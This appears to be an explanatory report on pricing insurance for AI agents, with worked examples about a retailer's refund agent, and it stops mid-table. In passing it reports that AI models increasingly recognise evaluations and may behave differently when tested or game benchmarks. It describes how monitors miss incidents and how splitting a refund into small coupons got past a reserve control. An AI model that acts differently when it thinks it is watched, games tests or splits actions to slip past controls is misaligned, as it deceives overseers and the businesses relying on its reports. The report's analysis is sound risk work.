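The two lists together contain 46 different overpayments, and about four more probably appear on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to notice the same large payments, and it doesn't cover disclosures of customers' data, which neither group was looking for.

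The share of incidents that monitoring catches may also fall over time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release to track how easily monitors can catch a model doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening in those tests, some faster than the researchers had expected. If the retailer's monitoring caught 83% of incidents under an old model and 60% under a new one, an unchanged count of detected incidents would mean that actual incidents had risen by 38%. The retailer should therefore measure that share again whenever the model changes.

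### Selection and editing

An accurate record can still mislead if its owner chooses which parts to show. At one serious incident per 200,000 runs, 22% of the retailer's quarters would have no serious incident, and 64% of years would include at least one such quarter. In most years, therefore, the retailer could show a record without a serious incident by reporting only its best quarter.

A developer's published record can be selective. In its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, Anthropic judged that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed an internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one.

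In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The withheld examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who had read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

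The reviewers' view was also limited, because they worked only from the internal report and depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write in it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

METR received the private report and extensive other data for its November work on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

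Careful wording can mislead as much as a missing example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's estimate. Publicly, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to two. Similarly, a retailer that reports "fewer than ten" serious incidents might have had nine.

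Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence, so the practical solution is to let an outsider see it and state whether it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers at least knew how much of the case they had to take on trust.

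Some people think this is too much trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement, because it has no settled methods for an auditor to apply. A company's unflattering disclosures offer some reassurance that it has not deleted everything embarrassing, but they cannot rule out that something worse is missing. For example, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the public version, lists a disclosure about unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources.

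An outsider can check a refund record more easily because the payment company keeps its own ledger. Suppose an assessor picks 300 payments at random from the ledger and asks for their traces. The assessor has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap if 1% of all traces are missing, but only about a 0.15% chance if the retailer has removed just the six worst runs of the year. The assessor should also ask for the traces of the 100 largest payments, though neither check would find a disclosure that the retailer had left out.

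### Stale records and forward-looking tests

Even a complete and accurate record may describe an agent that the retailer no longer uses. Trout and colleagues expect this to happen constantly. Actuaries extrapolate from past losses, which works when risks change slowly. But when Trout and colleagues wrote, the length of the tasks that coding agents could complete alone was doubling roughly every four months. At that pace it would grow eightfold over a one-year policy, and new uses and weaknesses appear about as quickly. They therefore want insurers to rely heavily on regular tests of the current system, which measure the customer's own agent rather than an industry average or last year's version.

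The argument is strongest for companies that keep giving their agents new work and weaker for the retailer's refund agent, which makes the same eight tool calls no matter how long a task the newest models can finish. The retailer's forecast depends on how much its own deployment has changed, which a dated list of changes will show.

Test results can also mislead, because an agent may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may consider this without acting on it, but if it does act on it, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in live use.

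Suppose that an agent makes a certain mistake in one in 1,000 refunds when it suspects nothing and in one in 10,000 when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate is

0.96 × 0.0001 + 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.000136

or about one in 7,400. If the agent never suspects a test in live use, the true rate is more than seven times higher. If it were just as suspicious of real customers, the test would give the right answer. An assessor would therefore want to know how often the agent suspects a test in live runs as well.

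The evidence that such suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. When AISI replayed the July incident and told the model that its target was a real person, the rate of attacks did not fall. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, the instructions described a simulation, but the models were acting on real systems. Cotra also notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks.

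Anthropic uses both kinds of evidence in its risk report. It argues that its latest models are unlikely to be severely misaligned in some undiscovered way, partly because of its experience with earlier models. The report lists as a limitation that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would undermine the argument from experience. It also lists the possibility that test awareness may be more common than the company believes, which would make the test results less reliable.

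Records from live use are still needed to check whether the tests predict incidents. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn over time which evaluation methods are most predictive, and that requires comparing test results with later incidents. For example, if the retailer's tests implied one serious incident per 400,000 runs and the agent then had one per 200,000, the retailer could double its next test-based estimate. That correction would be rough, because it would rest on only six incidents from one year. Risk estimates should rely more on the record while a deployment stays the same and shift toward tests just after it changes.

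### Discounting after a change

Different changes make different parts of the old record less useful.

| Change | Old data to discount | Old data that stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Error rates of every kind | The mix of requests; what each type of incident costs |
| New or altered tool | Failures that involve the tool | Failures in other steps |
| Wider permissions | The largest likely loss; near misses at the old limit | How often the agent gets an amount wrong |
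| Different users | Rates of complaints and attacks | Results for requests that both groups make |

Suppose three of the six serious incidents were overpayments and three were disclosures. If an engineer changes the payment tool so that it shows amounts in dollars, the assessor should give the overpayments less weight. The disclosures still count in full because the email tool hasn't changed. If the retailer raises the limit on refunds the agent can issue without approval from $200 to $5,000, the agent may be as accurate as before, but a record of small refunds is weak evidence of how much a mistake now costs.

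The retailer may not notice a change or may forget to report it. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could give insurers data on which model versions a customer uses, which tools its agents call and the general subject of the agents' output. If that subject shifted from customer support to financial advice, for instance, the old record would cover a different job. They also report, from their commercial partners' experience, that a company's use of AI often changes abruptly when it moves from a pilot to full production. An insurer should therefore give little weight to a record from the pilot.

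There is no formula for the size of the discount, and discounting can have the awkward effect of lowering the estimated incident rate. Suppose the retailer adopts a new model and the next 300,000 runs produce no known serious incidents. The table shows how the estimate depends on the weight the assessor gives to the old record of six incidents in 1.2 million runs.

| Weight of old record | Incidents counted | Runs counted | Estimated rate |
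|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 1.5 million | One per 250,000 |
| One quarter | 1.5 | 600,000 | One per 400,000 |
| None | 0 | 300,000 | Zero, with an upper bound of one per 100,000 |

The less weight the assessor gives a bad record, the safer the agent appears, even though nobody has learned anything new about it. A retailer that has had a bad year therefore has a reason to describe every update as a fresh start. To counter this, the assessor can make up the missing weight with data from similar deployments, and reduce the weight of good years by as much as that of bad ones.

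### Staged release and side-by-side comparison

The retailer can preserve more of its record by releasing changes in stages, with the new version handling a small share of the traffic first. A 1% share is 1,000 runs a month. If the new version has a fault that causes a serious incident once in 1,000 runs, the retailer should expect one $50,000 loss in the first month, compared with 100 losses totalling $5 million in a full release.

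A month without a serious incident at that stage shows only that the new version has no fault that is both common and serious. Even if the new version caused serious incidents ten times as often as the old one, 1,000 runs would almost certainly pass without one.

A side-by-side comparison gives more information because it uses frequent events. The retailer randomly assigns each customer to the old or the new version during the same weeks, and staff check the refunds without knowing which version made them. This keeps the season, customers and reviewers alike on both sides. Like a replay test, the comparison needs about 15,600 cases from each version to detect a rise in reversals from 0.5% to 0.75%. Collecting them takes nine or ten days if the retailer splits the traffic evenly.

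A retailer could first let the new version process copies of live requests while only the old version issues refunds. If the two disagree on 1% of refunds, staff have 1,000 cases a month to examine. This works better for the first decision in a conversation than for later ones, because by then the customer is replying to the old version's messages.

The assessor can use the comparison to adjust the old record instead of discarding it. If the new version has 20% fewer reversals, the assessor might lower the forecast from six serious incidents a year to 4.8. This assumes serious incidents fall in proportion to ordinary mistakes, an assumption that is often wrong.

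### Small failures and large losses

A falling incident rate does not rule out larger losses. Trout and colleagues' index shows incidents falling relative to use, but they think the worst losses from a single incident have been growing. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 Google was facing a lawsuit over false statements by its AI search feature that allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful death suits against AI companies followed, and Trout and colleagues expect that some could settle for millions or tens of millions. These are selected cases, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

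The balance between severe and milder harm can also shift when safety improves, as it did in anaesthesia. Trout and colleagues report that patient deaths fell from one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, deaths and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of malpractice claims to 32%. Using the 1970s mix to estimate deaths from later claims would therefore have produced far too high a figure.

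Small failures help estimate the risk of a large one when both have the same cause. Suppose a check on refund amounts blocks 50 refunds in a year because the agent misplaced the decimal point, making each one 100 times too large. If the agent is equally likely to make this error on a refund of any size, and 2% of correct refund amounts exceed $200, about one of the 50 blocked refunds should have been for more than $20,000. If the check misses one in ten of these errors, the retailer should expect to make a payment that large about once in ten years, even if it has never made one.

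The 50 misplaced decimal points provide no evidence about how often the agent discloses customers' data, or about the risk from attackers, who can look for the most valuable weakness and exploit it repeatedly once they find it.

The record is also least informative about rare, severe losses, which may matter most. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses the agent to steal the retailer's whole customer database, at a cost of $50 million. This adds $500,000 to the expected annual loss, more than the $300,000 from all six ordinary serious incidents. Yet ten years of records would have about a 90% chance of containing no such theft.

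An assessor has to estimate losses like this from what the agent can do. Trout and colleagues recommend red teaming, which can reveal the most sensitive data an attacker could extract or the largest payment they could trigger. But a failed attack shows only that those testers did not succeed with the methods they tried. Hard limits are better evidence. If the payment system rejects any refund above $5,000, a single refund cannot cause a larger loss, whichever model the agent uses. If the database returns only the record of the customer in the current conversation, a successful attack exposes one customer at a time. An agent with broad access has no such limits, which is one reason to think that only a narrowly defined role can be priced.

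## Using the record to set or change a premium

Even when an agent has a narrow role, an insurer has to decide how much the premium should depend on data about that agent. The insurer can use the data in four ways.

| Use | Data needed | Example at the retailer | When the price responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering exposure | Number of runs | The retailer pays 25 cents for each run | When the insurer totals the runs |
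| Rating features of the system | Permissions, safeguards, type of business | A lower rate because the payment system rejects refunds above $5,000 | At the start of the policy or at renewal |
| Rating past experience | Incidents and runs so far | A lower rate after a good year | Usually at renewal |
| Repricing during a run | The trace up to that moment | A higher price once the agent requests a large refund | Within seconds |

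Metering changes the retailer's bill but not its rate. If the retailer expects 1.2 million runs and completes 1.5 million, the bill at 25 cents a run rises from $300,000 to $375,000, even though the insurer doesn't consider the agent any riskier. Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue, which Trout and colleagues consider crude. They would rather measure use directly, so that light users stop subsidising heavy ones. Motor insurers do this with devices that record how people drive commercial vehicles.

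### A schematic pricing formula

Trout and colleagues combine the main ingredients of a premium in one formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss, which is $300,000 a year for the refund agent. The next three adjust it. Suppose the insurer takes off 15% because the payment system caps refunds, treats retail as an average sector, adds 20% for accumulation risk and wants a profit margin of 10%:

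$300,000 × 0.85 × 1.0 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = $340,000

The formula has no separate term for the insurer's expenses. If expenses were another 25% of the premium, the divisor would be 0.65 and the premium about $471,000.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to assess system specifications in as much detail as they assess houses in areas prone to wildfire, where underwriters consider the slope of the land, the prevailing wind and the building materials. Zhu (2026) puts most weight on permissions in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, a study of how insurers could cover agents. An agent that can start payments, contact outsiders or change live systems is a different risk from a closely supervised research assistant, even if both use the same model.

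Other kinds of insurance show how large the discounts could be. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely discount premiums by up to 25% for customers with excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication and reliable backups. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. A 25% discount on $340,000 would save the retailer $85,000 a year. But these percentages are maximums from two other fields, and they are not evidence that any safeguard on an AI agent cuts claims by a quarter.

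Multiplying the terms can also count one safeguard twice. If the insurer estimates the probability of an incident by testing the agent with the refund cap switched on, the result already reflects the cap, and taking off another 15% for it would make the premium too low. The specifications term should cover only what the tests and the record leave out, such as whether anyone is on call at weekends.

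### Weighing a customer's record against its class

An insurer rarely prices a customer on the customer's own record alone, because that record is usually short, so it also uses the average for similar customers. Credibility is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the insurer gives to the customer's own record. The actuary Hans Bühlmann published the classic version of this method in 1967. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a gradual move from the standard rate towards observed experience.

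Suppose the average for a class of refund agents is two serious incidents per 100,000 runs. This is a much riskier class than the pool of 50 agents described earlier. Write *f* for the retailer's true rate per 100,000 runs. The insurer does not know *f*, but it knows that rates differ between customers, and it describes the differences with a gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that cannot be negative. The curve has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its height at *f* is proportional to

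*f*^(*a* − 1) × e^(−*bf*)

Its mean is *a* ÷ *b*. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the mean is 2, as required, and the standard deviation between customers is about 1.4.

The retailer then completes *m* hundred thousand runs and has *N* incidents. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the probability of that record is proportional to

*f*^*N* × e^(−*mf*)

Multiplying the two expressions gives the insurer's updated view of *f*:

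*f*^(*a* + *N* − 1) × e^(−(*b* + *m*)*f*)

This is another gamma curve, with *a* + *N* in place of *a* and *b* + *m* in place of *b*, so its mean is

(*a* + *N*) ÷ (*b* + *m*)

In effect, the insurer adds an imaginary record of two incidents in 100,000 runs to the retailer's real one. The same estimate can be written as a weighted average, with credibility *Z* as the weight:

estimate = *Z* × (*N* ÷ *m*) + (1 − *Z*) × (*a* ÷ *b*), where *Z* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *b*)

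After 300,000 runs without an incident, *Z* is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 and the estimate is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 incidents per 100,000 runs. The table gives the results for other records, assuming each incident costs $50,000.

| Record that counts | Credibility | Estimated incidents per 100,000 runs | Expected loss per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | $100,000 |
| 300,000 runs, no incidents | 0.75 | 0.5 | $25,000 |
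| 300,000 runs, one incident | 0.75 | 0.75 | $37,500 |
| 1.2 million runs, six incidents | 0.92 | 0.62 | $30,800 |
| Latest 50,000 runs only, no incidents | 0.33 | 1.33 | $66,700 |

The last row applies if the retailer changed its model after 250,000 of the 300,000 runs and the insurer ignores everything before the change. Nothing has gone wrong, but the expected loss is $41,700 higher per 100,000 runs than if the whole record counted. At 1.2 million runs a year, that would add about $500,000 to the annual premium, so the retailer might put off an update that would make the agent safer. Giving the old runs partial weight would reduce this problem.

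One incident in 300,000 runs raises the expected loss by $12,500 per 100,000 runs, or $150,000 over a year. The yearly increase is three times the cost of the incident, which gives the retailer a reason to hide it.

The $25,000 estimate is also uncertain. After 300,000 clean runs, the updated curve gives a 95% probability that the true rate is between 0.06 and 1.4 incidents per 100,000 runs, so the expected loss could be from $3,000 to $70,000.

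The expected loss depends heavily on *b*, the weight of the class average. In this model, *b* is the class mean divided by the variance of customers' true rates, here 2 ÷ 2 = 1, or 100,000 runs. If customers were more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1.4, *b* would be 800,000 runs. The same clean record would then have a credibility of only 0.27, and the expected loss would fall only to $72,700, instead of $25,000.

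An insurer needs records from many customers to estimate how much they differ. Zhu doubts that insurers of agents will have such records soon, because claims are few, the technology keeps changing, and customers that share a model can fail together. By the time the data are good enough for ordinary credibility methods, the market may already have settled its contracts and lost its safer customers. Zhu therefore recommends pricing mainly from exposure, permissions and hypothetical loss scenarios. An insurer can still use the credibility formula in the meantime if it treats *b* as a guess and checks how much the premium changes with different values of *b*.

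### Pricing a run from its trace

Xu and colleagues would price each run separately. They insure a combination of customer, task and trace, because the same command can be harmless on a test copy and ruinous on live data. Their software sorts every action in a trace into a class, such as read, write, message, payment or delete, and scores it on five dimensions:

- irreversibility (α), from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion
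- blast radius (β), which grows with the number of files, records or outside parties affected
- uncertainty (γ) about whether the agent chose the right action
- timing (δ), the action's position in the run
- attribution (ε), how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss

The score of an action is

*r* = α × (*w*₁σ(β) + *w*₂γ + *w*₃δ + *w*₄ε)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights differ by field; for coding they are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25. Reading a file always scores zero because its α is zero and α multiplies everything else. α is 0.80 for sending an email and 0.90 for completing a payment. The treatment of timing is inconsistent, because the algorithm gives later actions a higher score while the scoring guide says earlier ones should count for more.

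The risk score of the whole run, *R*, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the worst fifth of the actions. The second part stops a long series of harmless steps from hiding one dangerous step. A further formula converts *R* into a probability of loss:

*p* = σ(6*R* − 3)

A run with no risky actions has a *p* of 4.7%. The numbers 6 and −3 are defaults that an insurer would adjust for each field. The expected claim is this probability times the claimable part of the loss, which Xu and colleagues work out as described earlier:

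*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

Here *S* is the loss, *D* the deductible, *C* the limit, ρ the customer's share and *v* the discount for doubt. E means the average over possible losses. The premium is

*P* = (1 + θ) × E[*L*] + λ × CVaR₉₅(*L*)

CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for it. The other loading, θ, is a fixed percentage.

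In the paper's worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a live customer database without a trial run. Of the ten actions in the trace, eight score zero, the fix scores 0.081 and the conversion scores 0.621. This gives an *R* of 0.290 and a *p* of 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the premium is $12,324, including a $50 administration charge.

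The $12,324 price of insuring one repair is more useful as a reason to pause before converting the database than as a premium, since nobody would pay it. Xu and colleagues put the cost of an engineer's review at $80, so a review pays for itself if it reduces the expected loss by slightly more than 1%.

The result is sensitive to small choices. The worked case uses only the single worst action as its tail, but the worst fifth of ten actions is two. Averaging those two would lower the expected loss to about $3,800 and *p* to about 13%, which is below the 15% at which the example's safety rule raises an alert.

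### Changing the price during the run

The price can also change as the trace grows:

*P*ₜ = *P*₀ × *p*ₜ ÷ *p*₀

*P*₀ is the premium before the agent acts, *p*₀ is the probability of loss at that point, and *p*ₜ is the probability of loss after *t* actions. In the database case, the premium stays level through six reads, rises by about a quarter after the repair, and reaches 4.8 times its starting value after the conversion.

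With Xu and colleagues' default settings, a run consisting only of harmless reads cannot become cheaper, although they suggest it could. Since *p*₀ is already the probability for a run with a risk score of zero, the price can only fall back towards its starting point after a rise. They also foresee that customers might stop a run just before an expensive step and start again, and propose charging such runs at the higher price.

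The method requires the agent to have a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of past runs an insurer needs grows in proportion to the number of trace features it must consider. A defined role limits the number of features, but nothing limits it for a general-purpose agent. An analyst could still compress that agent's traces into a few numbers, but neither the customer nor a claims adjuster could check the choice of numbers against the contract. The theorem leaves some constants unspecified, so an insurer cannot use it to determine whether a thousand runs are enough or a million are necessary.

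The refund agent has a defined role, but the scoring suits it badly. None of the five dimensions measures the payment amount, so a $40 refund and a $50,000 refund could get almost the same score. A run that wrongly refuses a refund may consist entirely of reads and score zero. Xu and colleagues noticed a related problem in customer service tasks, where runs with few actions often failed because a policy had blocked the agent. In such work, runs with higher risk scores can fail less often, so the insurer would have to recalibrate the formula.

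### How good the trace prices are

The paper's main results come from three different tests.

| Test | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the price | 25,000 synthetic runs | Average error of $17,700 with one price for everyone, $569 with trace prices |
| Tail loss | 1,000 real coding traces | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases down by 72% |
| Prediction of failure | 5,000 real coding traces | AUC of 0.637 |

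The fall in pricing error is due in large part to a weak baseline, which charges every customer the same price, whether they have $2,000 or $250,000 at stake. Any insurer that asked what business the customer was in would do better. Xu and colleagues tested a price based on the type of customer and task, and found that it was more accurate than the single price but less accurate than the trace price.

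The synthetic traces also made the task easy. For each run, the simulator drew a hidden probability of failure and then produced the action scores from it, with a little noise. Because the scores closely tracked that probability, the risk estimates ranked runs almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.948.

Real traces were much less informative. An AUC of 0.637 means that, given one failed run and one successful run, the model rates the failed one as riskier 63.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tools reached 0.676, so the simpler model was only slightly less accurate, and it is easier to explain to a customer. However, *R* alone scored only 0.548. This figure is more relevant because the premium formula uses *R*, and converting *R* into a probability does not change the order of the runs. The test also measured whether the agent had completed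 its coding task, not whether it had caused a loss.

The 72% fall in tail loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, came from stopping actions. Accurate premiums alone did not reduce tail loss. Choosing runs for review by their trace scores sent 18.8% of runs to review and left a tail loss of $3,069. A simpler rule, which stopped every deletion, database change and financial action, sent 25.7% to review and left a tail loss of $5,018, so the traces did help to choose what to review. But nobody reviewed any runs in this test, and the calculation assumes that each review removes a set share of the expected loss. Real reviewers might remove much less, since Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

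A more basic problem with every dollar figure in the paper is that no insurer paid any of the losses. For the real traces, the researchers wrote rules to calculate the "loss", and those rules use the same trace scores and customer values as the price. A small error therefore shows mainly that one formula can reproduce another. If the rules valued a ruined database at $29,200 and the true average were $292,000, the reported error would not change, but an insurer would collect only a tenth of what it needed.

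Xu and colleagues call this the strongest threat to their results and offer several checks. An expert reviewed 300 labels and accepted 295 unchanged, but was given suggested answers and judged whether they were plausible, not whether the amounts were right. All but one of 10,037 public cyber incidents fitted the paper's categories of loss, but this is little evidence about cost. The amounts in a list of 31 public cases range from $812, for Air Canada's invented refund policy, to $2.3 billion, for an attack on a US payment company. That range is too wide to confirm any particular price.

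They conclude that the results can rank pricing methods but cannot set rates. The rules partly determine even the ranking. A proper test would fix the pricing formula in advance, collect a year of paid claims from many customers, and check whether the runs with higher prices had cost more in claims.

### Pricing each action before it runs

Chen moves the calculation to the moment before an action. The result limits what the agent may do and is not a premium the customer pays. The software holds a budget of reserves, and each risky action has to fit within what remains.

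Suppose the refund agent asks to refund $500. The software puts the request into a standard form and looks up the safe alternative for that kind of action, here a draft for a person to approve. It then calculates a reserve, a cautious estimate of how much more money the refund could lose than the draft would. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it and issues a one-time token for that refund. The payment system accepts the token only if nothing relevant has changed in the meantime. If the reserve does not fit, the software sends the request to a person. The model never holds the payment password, so even a manipulated model can only make requests.

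The budget shrinks by the full reserve even if the action causes no loss, so an agent can exhaust its budget without causing any. But deducting the full reserve lets Chen bound the total loss. If each reserve has a small chance of being too low, the chance that losses ever exceed the reserves is at most the sum of those chances. To keep that sum at 5% over 20 actions, each reserve must be large enough 99.75% of the time. Insurers of agents mostly lack the data needed to estimate such rare losses.

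Chen tried the method on a refund simulator with five invented requests, including a routine return and a suspected fraud. The simulator also penalized refusing valid requests, since otherwise the best policy would be to refuse everything. "Authority" in the table is the share of the agent's consequential actions that went ahead, weighted by importance.

| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
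|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Reserve budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Reserve budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Reserve budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Reserve budget of 1,000 or more | 100% | $302 |

With a budget of 700, the agent had slightly more freedom than under the fixed cap and lost about half as much. The comparison is weak evidence because it rests on five scenarios written by the method's designer, but it shows how an insurer could trade freedom against loss.

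Chen also applied the method to database changes and to published traces of retail and airline agents. The budget needed to release half of an agent's authority ranged from 289 for refunds to 6,457 for databases, a 22-fold difference. Chen attributes this ranking to how hard the worst actions in each field are to undo. The reserves are Chen's estimates, so insurers should not use the 22-fold difference to set real premiums.

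In a live trial, three language models worked on two database tasks, five times each. With a budget of 500, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs, which was almost guaranteed because deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,400. With a budget of 6,500, the two OpenAI models deleted the table every time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five runs. An insurer that knew only the budget would have missed that difference, so the choice of model should affect the premium even when the controls are identical.

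The trials also exposed a way to cheat. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, more than the budget of 500, but ten coupons of $50 each needed none because each fell under a cap for small payments. Chen closed the gap by adding up what each customer receives over a period and calculating the reserve on the total *E*:

reserve = 1.5 × max(*E* − 50, 0)

The software also prices the whole set of coupons before it releases any of them. For the retailer, a $50,000 refund would need a reserve of almost $75,000, so the software would stop it immediately. But an agent that overpaid 10,000 different customers by a dollar each would not use any of the budget, since every customer's total could stay below $50. Routine confirmation emails, by contrast, would use up the budget unless the contract exempted them, because Chen classes messages to customers as commitments to outsiders, the hardest kind to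 reverse.

### Why accurate prices do not remove accumulation risk

An insurer could price every customer correctly and still go bankrupt. Suppose it covers 1,000 retailers whose agents all use one model. In an ordinary year each retailer loses $300,000, but there is a 1% chance that a faulty update costs every one of them $5 million. The expected loss is

0.99 × $300,000 + 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $347,000

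The insurer charges each retailer exactly this amount and collects $347 million. In the year of the faulty update, it owes $5 billion.

Ordinary bad luck averages out over many customers. With six independent incidents expected a year, one retailer's losses have a standard deviation of about $122,000, but the average over 1,000 retailers has one of less than $4,000. A shared failure does not average out. Xu and colleagues show that, as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

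*q*(1 − *q*)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

where *q* is the probability of the shared failure and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average claims with and without it. In the example, the standard deviation stays at about $468,000 per retailer, whether the insurer has a thousand customers or a million.

An insurer cannot detect this risk from past records. All 1,000 retailers might have had clean years before the update, and the credibility formula would then have cut all their premiums at the same time.

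A limit on each policy helps more than a better forecast. If the insurer pays at most $1 million per retailer a year, the bad year costs it $1 billion, or $700,000 per retailer more than an ordinary year. If investors want 8% a year to keep that extra money available, that adds $56,000 per retailer, while the expected extra claims add only $7,000. These two amounts total 21% of the ordinary expected loss, close to the 20% loading in the pricing formula example. Doubling the chance of a faulty update would add only another $7,000, so the loading depends far more on how bad the worst year could be than on how likely it is.

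Xu and colleagues' simulations also support this. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in 23.8% of simulated portfolios when the formula included a charge for tail losses, and in 1.7% when it didn't. With λ at 1.0, the figures were 79.8% and 4.5%. Fewer customers bought the more expensive policies.

Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is still low, or manageable through exclusions, but expect that to change quickly. They suggest excluding losses caused by a failure at the model provider. To apply such an exclusion to a bad refund, a claims adjuster might have to rerun the conversation on the model without the retailer's instructions and tools to see whether the mistake recurred. The exclusion would also leave the retailer without cover for a fault it could neither see nor fix.

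Zhu recommends that insurers limit their total exposure to each model provider and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer might take a fixed share of all premiums and claims, or start paying when the year's claims pass an agreed total. Reinsurance spreads the loss more widely, but a reinsurer that covers many insurers may find that they all insure agents that run on the same model.

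### What the law allows during a policy

Insurers cannot always raise a price as soon as the data change. Under a section of California's Insurance Code that Counsel Stack reproduces, once a commercial policy has been in effect for more than 60 days, the insurer cannot raise "the rate upon which the premium is based" during the policy period unless it sends the customer and the broker written notice at least 30 days before, with the date and the reasons. The same rule covers lower limits and new conditions. Even with notice, the section restricts when such changes can take effect.

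Suppose the retailer switches models in the fifth month and the insurer's estimate rises from $25,000 to $66,700 per 100,000 runs. During the 30-day notice period, the agent would complete about 100,000 more runs at the old rate. Trout and colleagues propose raising premiums for policyholders that fail to fix problems found in an audit. In California, an insurer that did this before renewal would face the same restrictions.

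Metering probably avoids the problem, because if the policy charges 25 cents a run, more runs raise the bill but not the rate. Xu and colleagues' running update is harder to reconcile with the rule, because an insurer cannot give 30 days' notice of a price that changes mid-task. The insurer could write the formula into the policy from the start and argue that it was only applying an agreed rate, but the wording of the rule does not settle whether that argument would succeed. Chen's budget raises fewer difficulties, provided that both sides agree on it at the outset, because it changes what the agent may do without changing the premium.

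California law makes at least one exception to the general rule. Public.Law's *Insurance Code section 676.4* lets insurers change rates for licensed health care facilities while policies are in force, but only on the recommendation of an advisory committee with a majority of facility representatives. The California Department of Insurance's *Review Standards Checklist* (2022) lists the general rule among the provisions for commercial policies, so an insurer should expect the regulator to look for it.

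The New York State Senate's *Commercial lines insurance; cancellation and renewal provisions*, the text of the state's law, also sets a "required policy period" of one year from the date an insurer issues or renews a commercial policy. But the state gives insurers more freedom over the prices they offer large customers. According to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Loosens Regulations for Large Commercial Insureds* (2011), insurers need not file their rates or get their policy wording approved for companies that pay more than $25,000 a year in commercial property and casualty premiums. The retailer's $340,000 premium is above that threshold, so an insurer could offer it an experimental formula without filing it first. The insurer would still have to check the rules on cancellation and renewal, because the exemption covers only filing and approval.

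California's rule restricts rate increases but not reductions. An insurer could therefore start the retailer at the class rate, with an expected loss of $100,000 per 100,000 runs, and lower the rate as evidence arrives. Under the credibility formula, the expected loss would fall to $50,000 after one month without an incident, $33,300 after two and $25,000 after three. If an incident then occurred, the insurer could stop further reductions immediately, but it would have to meet the legal conditions before raising the rate.

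## Insurance policies that require or reward telemetry

Policy-linked telemetry is telemetry that an insurance contract requires, rewards or uses to set its terms. It ranges from a summary of last year's logs attached to an application to a live connection that shows the insurer every refund an agent issues. An insurer that lowers its rate as evidence arrives needs new evidence every month, so the contract has to specify who supplies it and what happens if they stop.

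### Five forms, and a feed that fails

Suppose the retailer's trace store goes down for six hours, and during that time the refund agent sends $50,000 to a customer who was owed $500. After a $10,000 deductible, the retailer claims $39,500 from its insurer. The table shows how the outage would affect that claim under five kinds of clause.

| Form | Example | If the feed fails on the day of the loss |
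|---|---|---|
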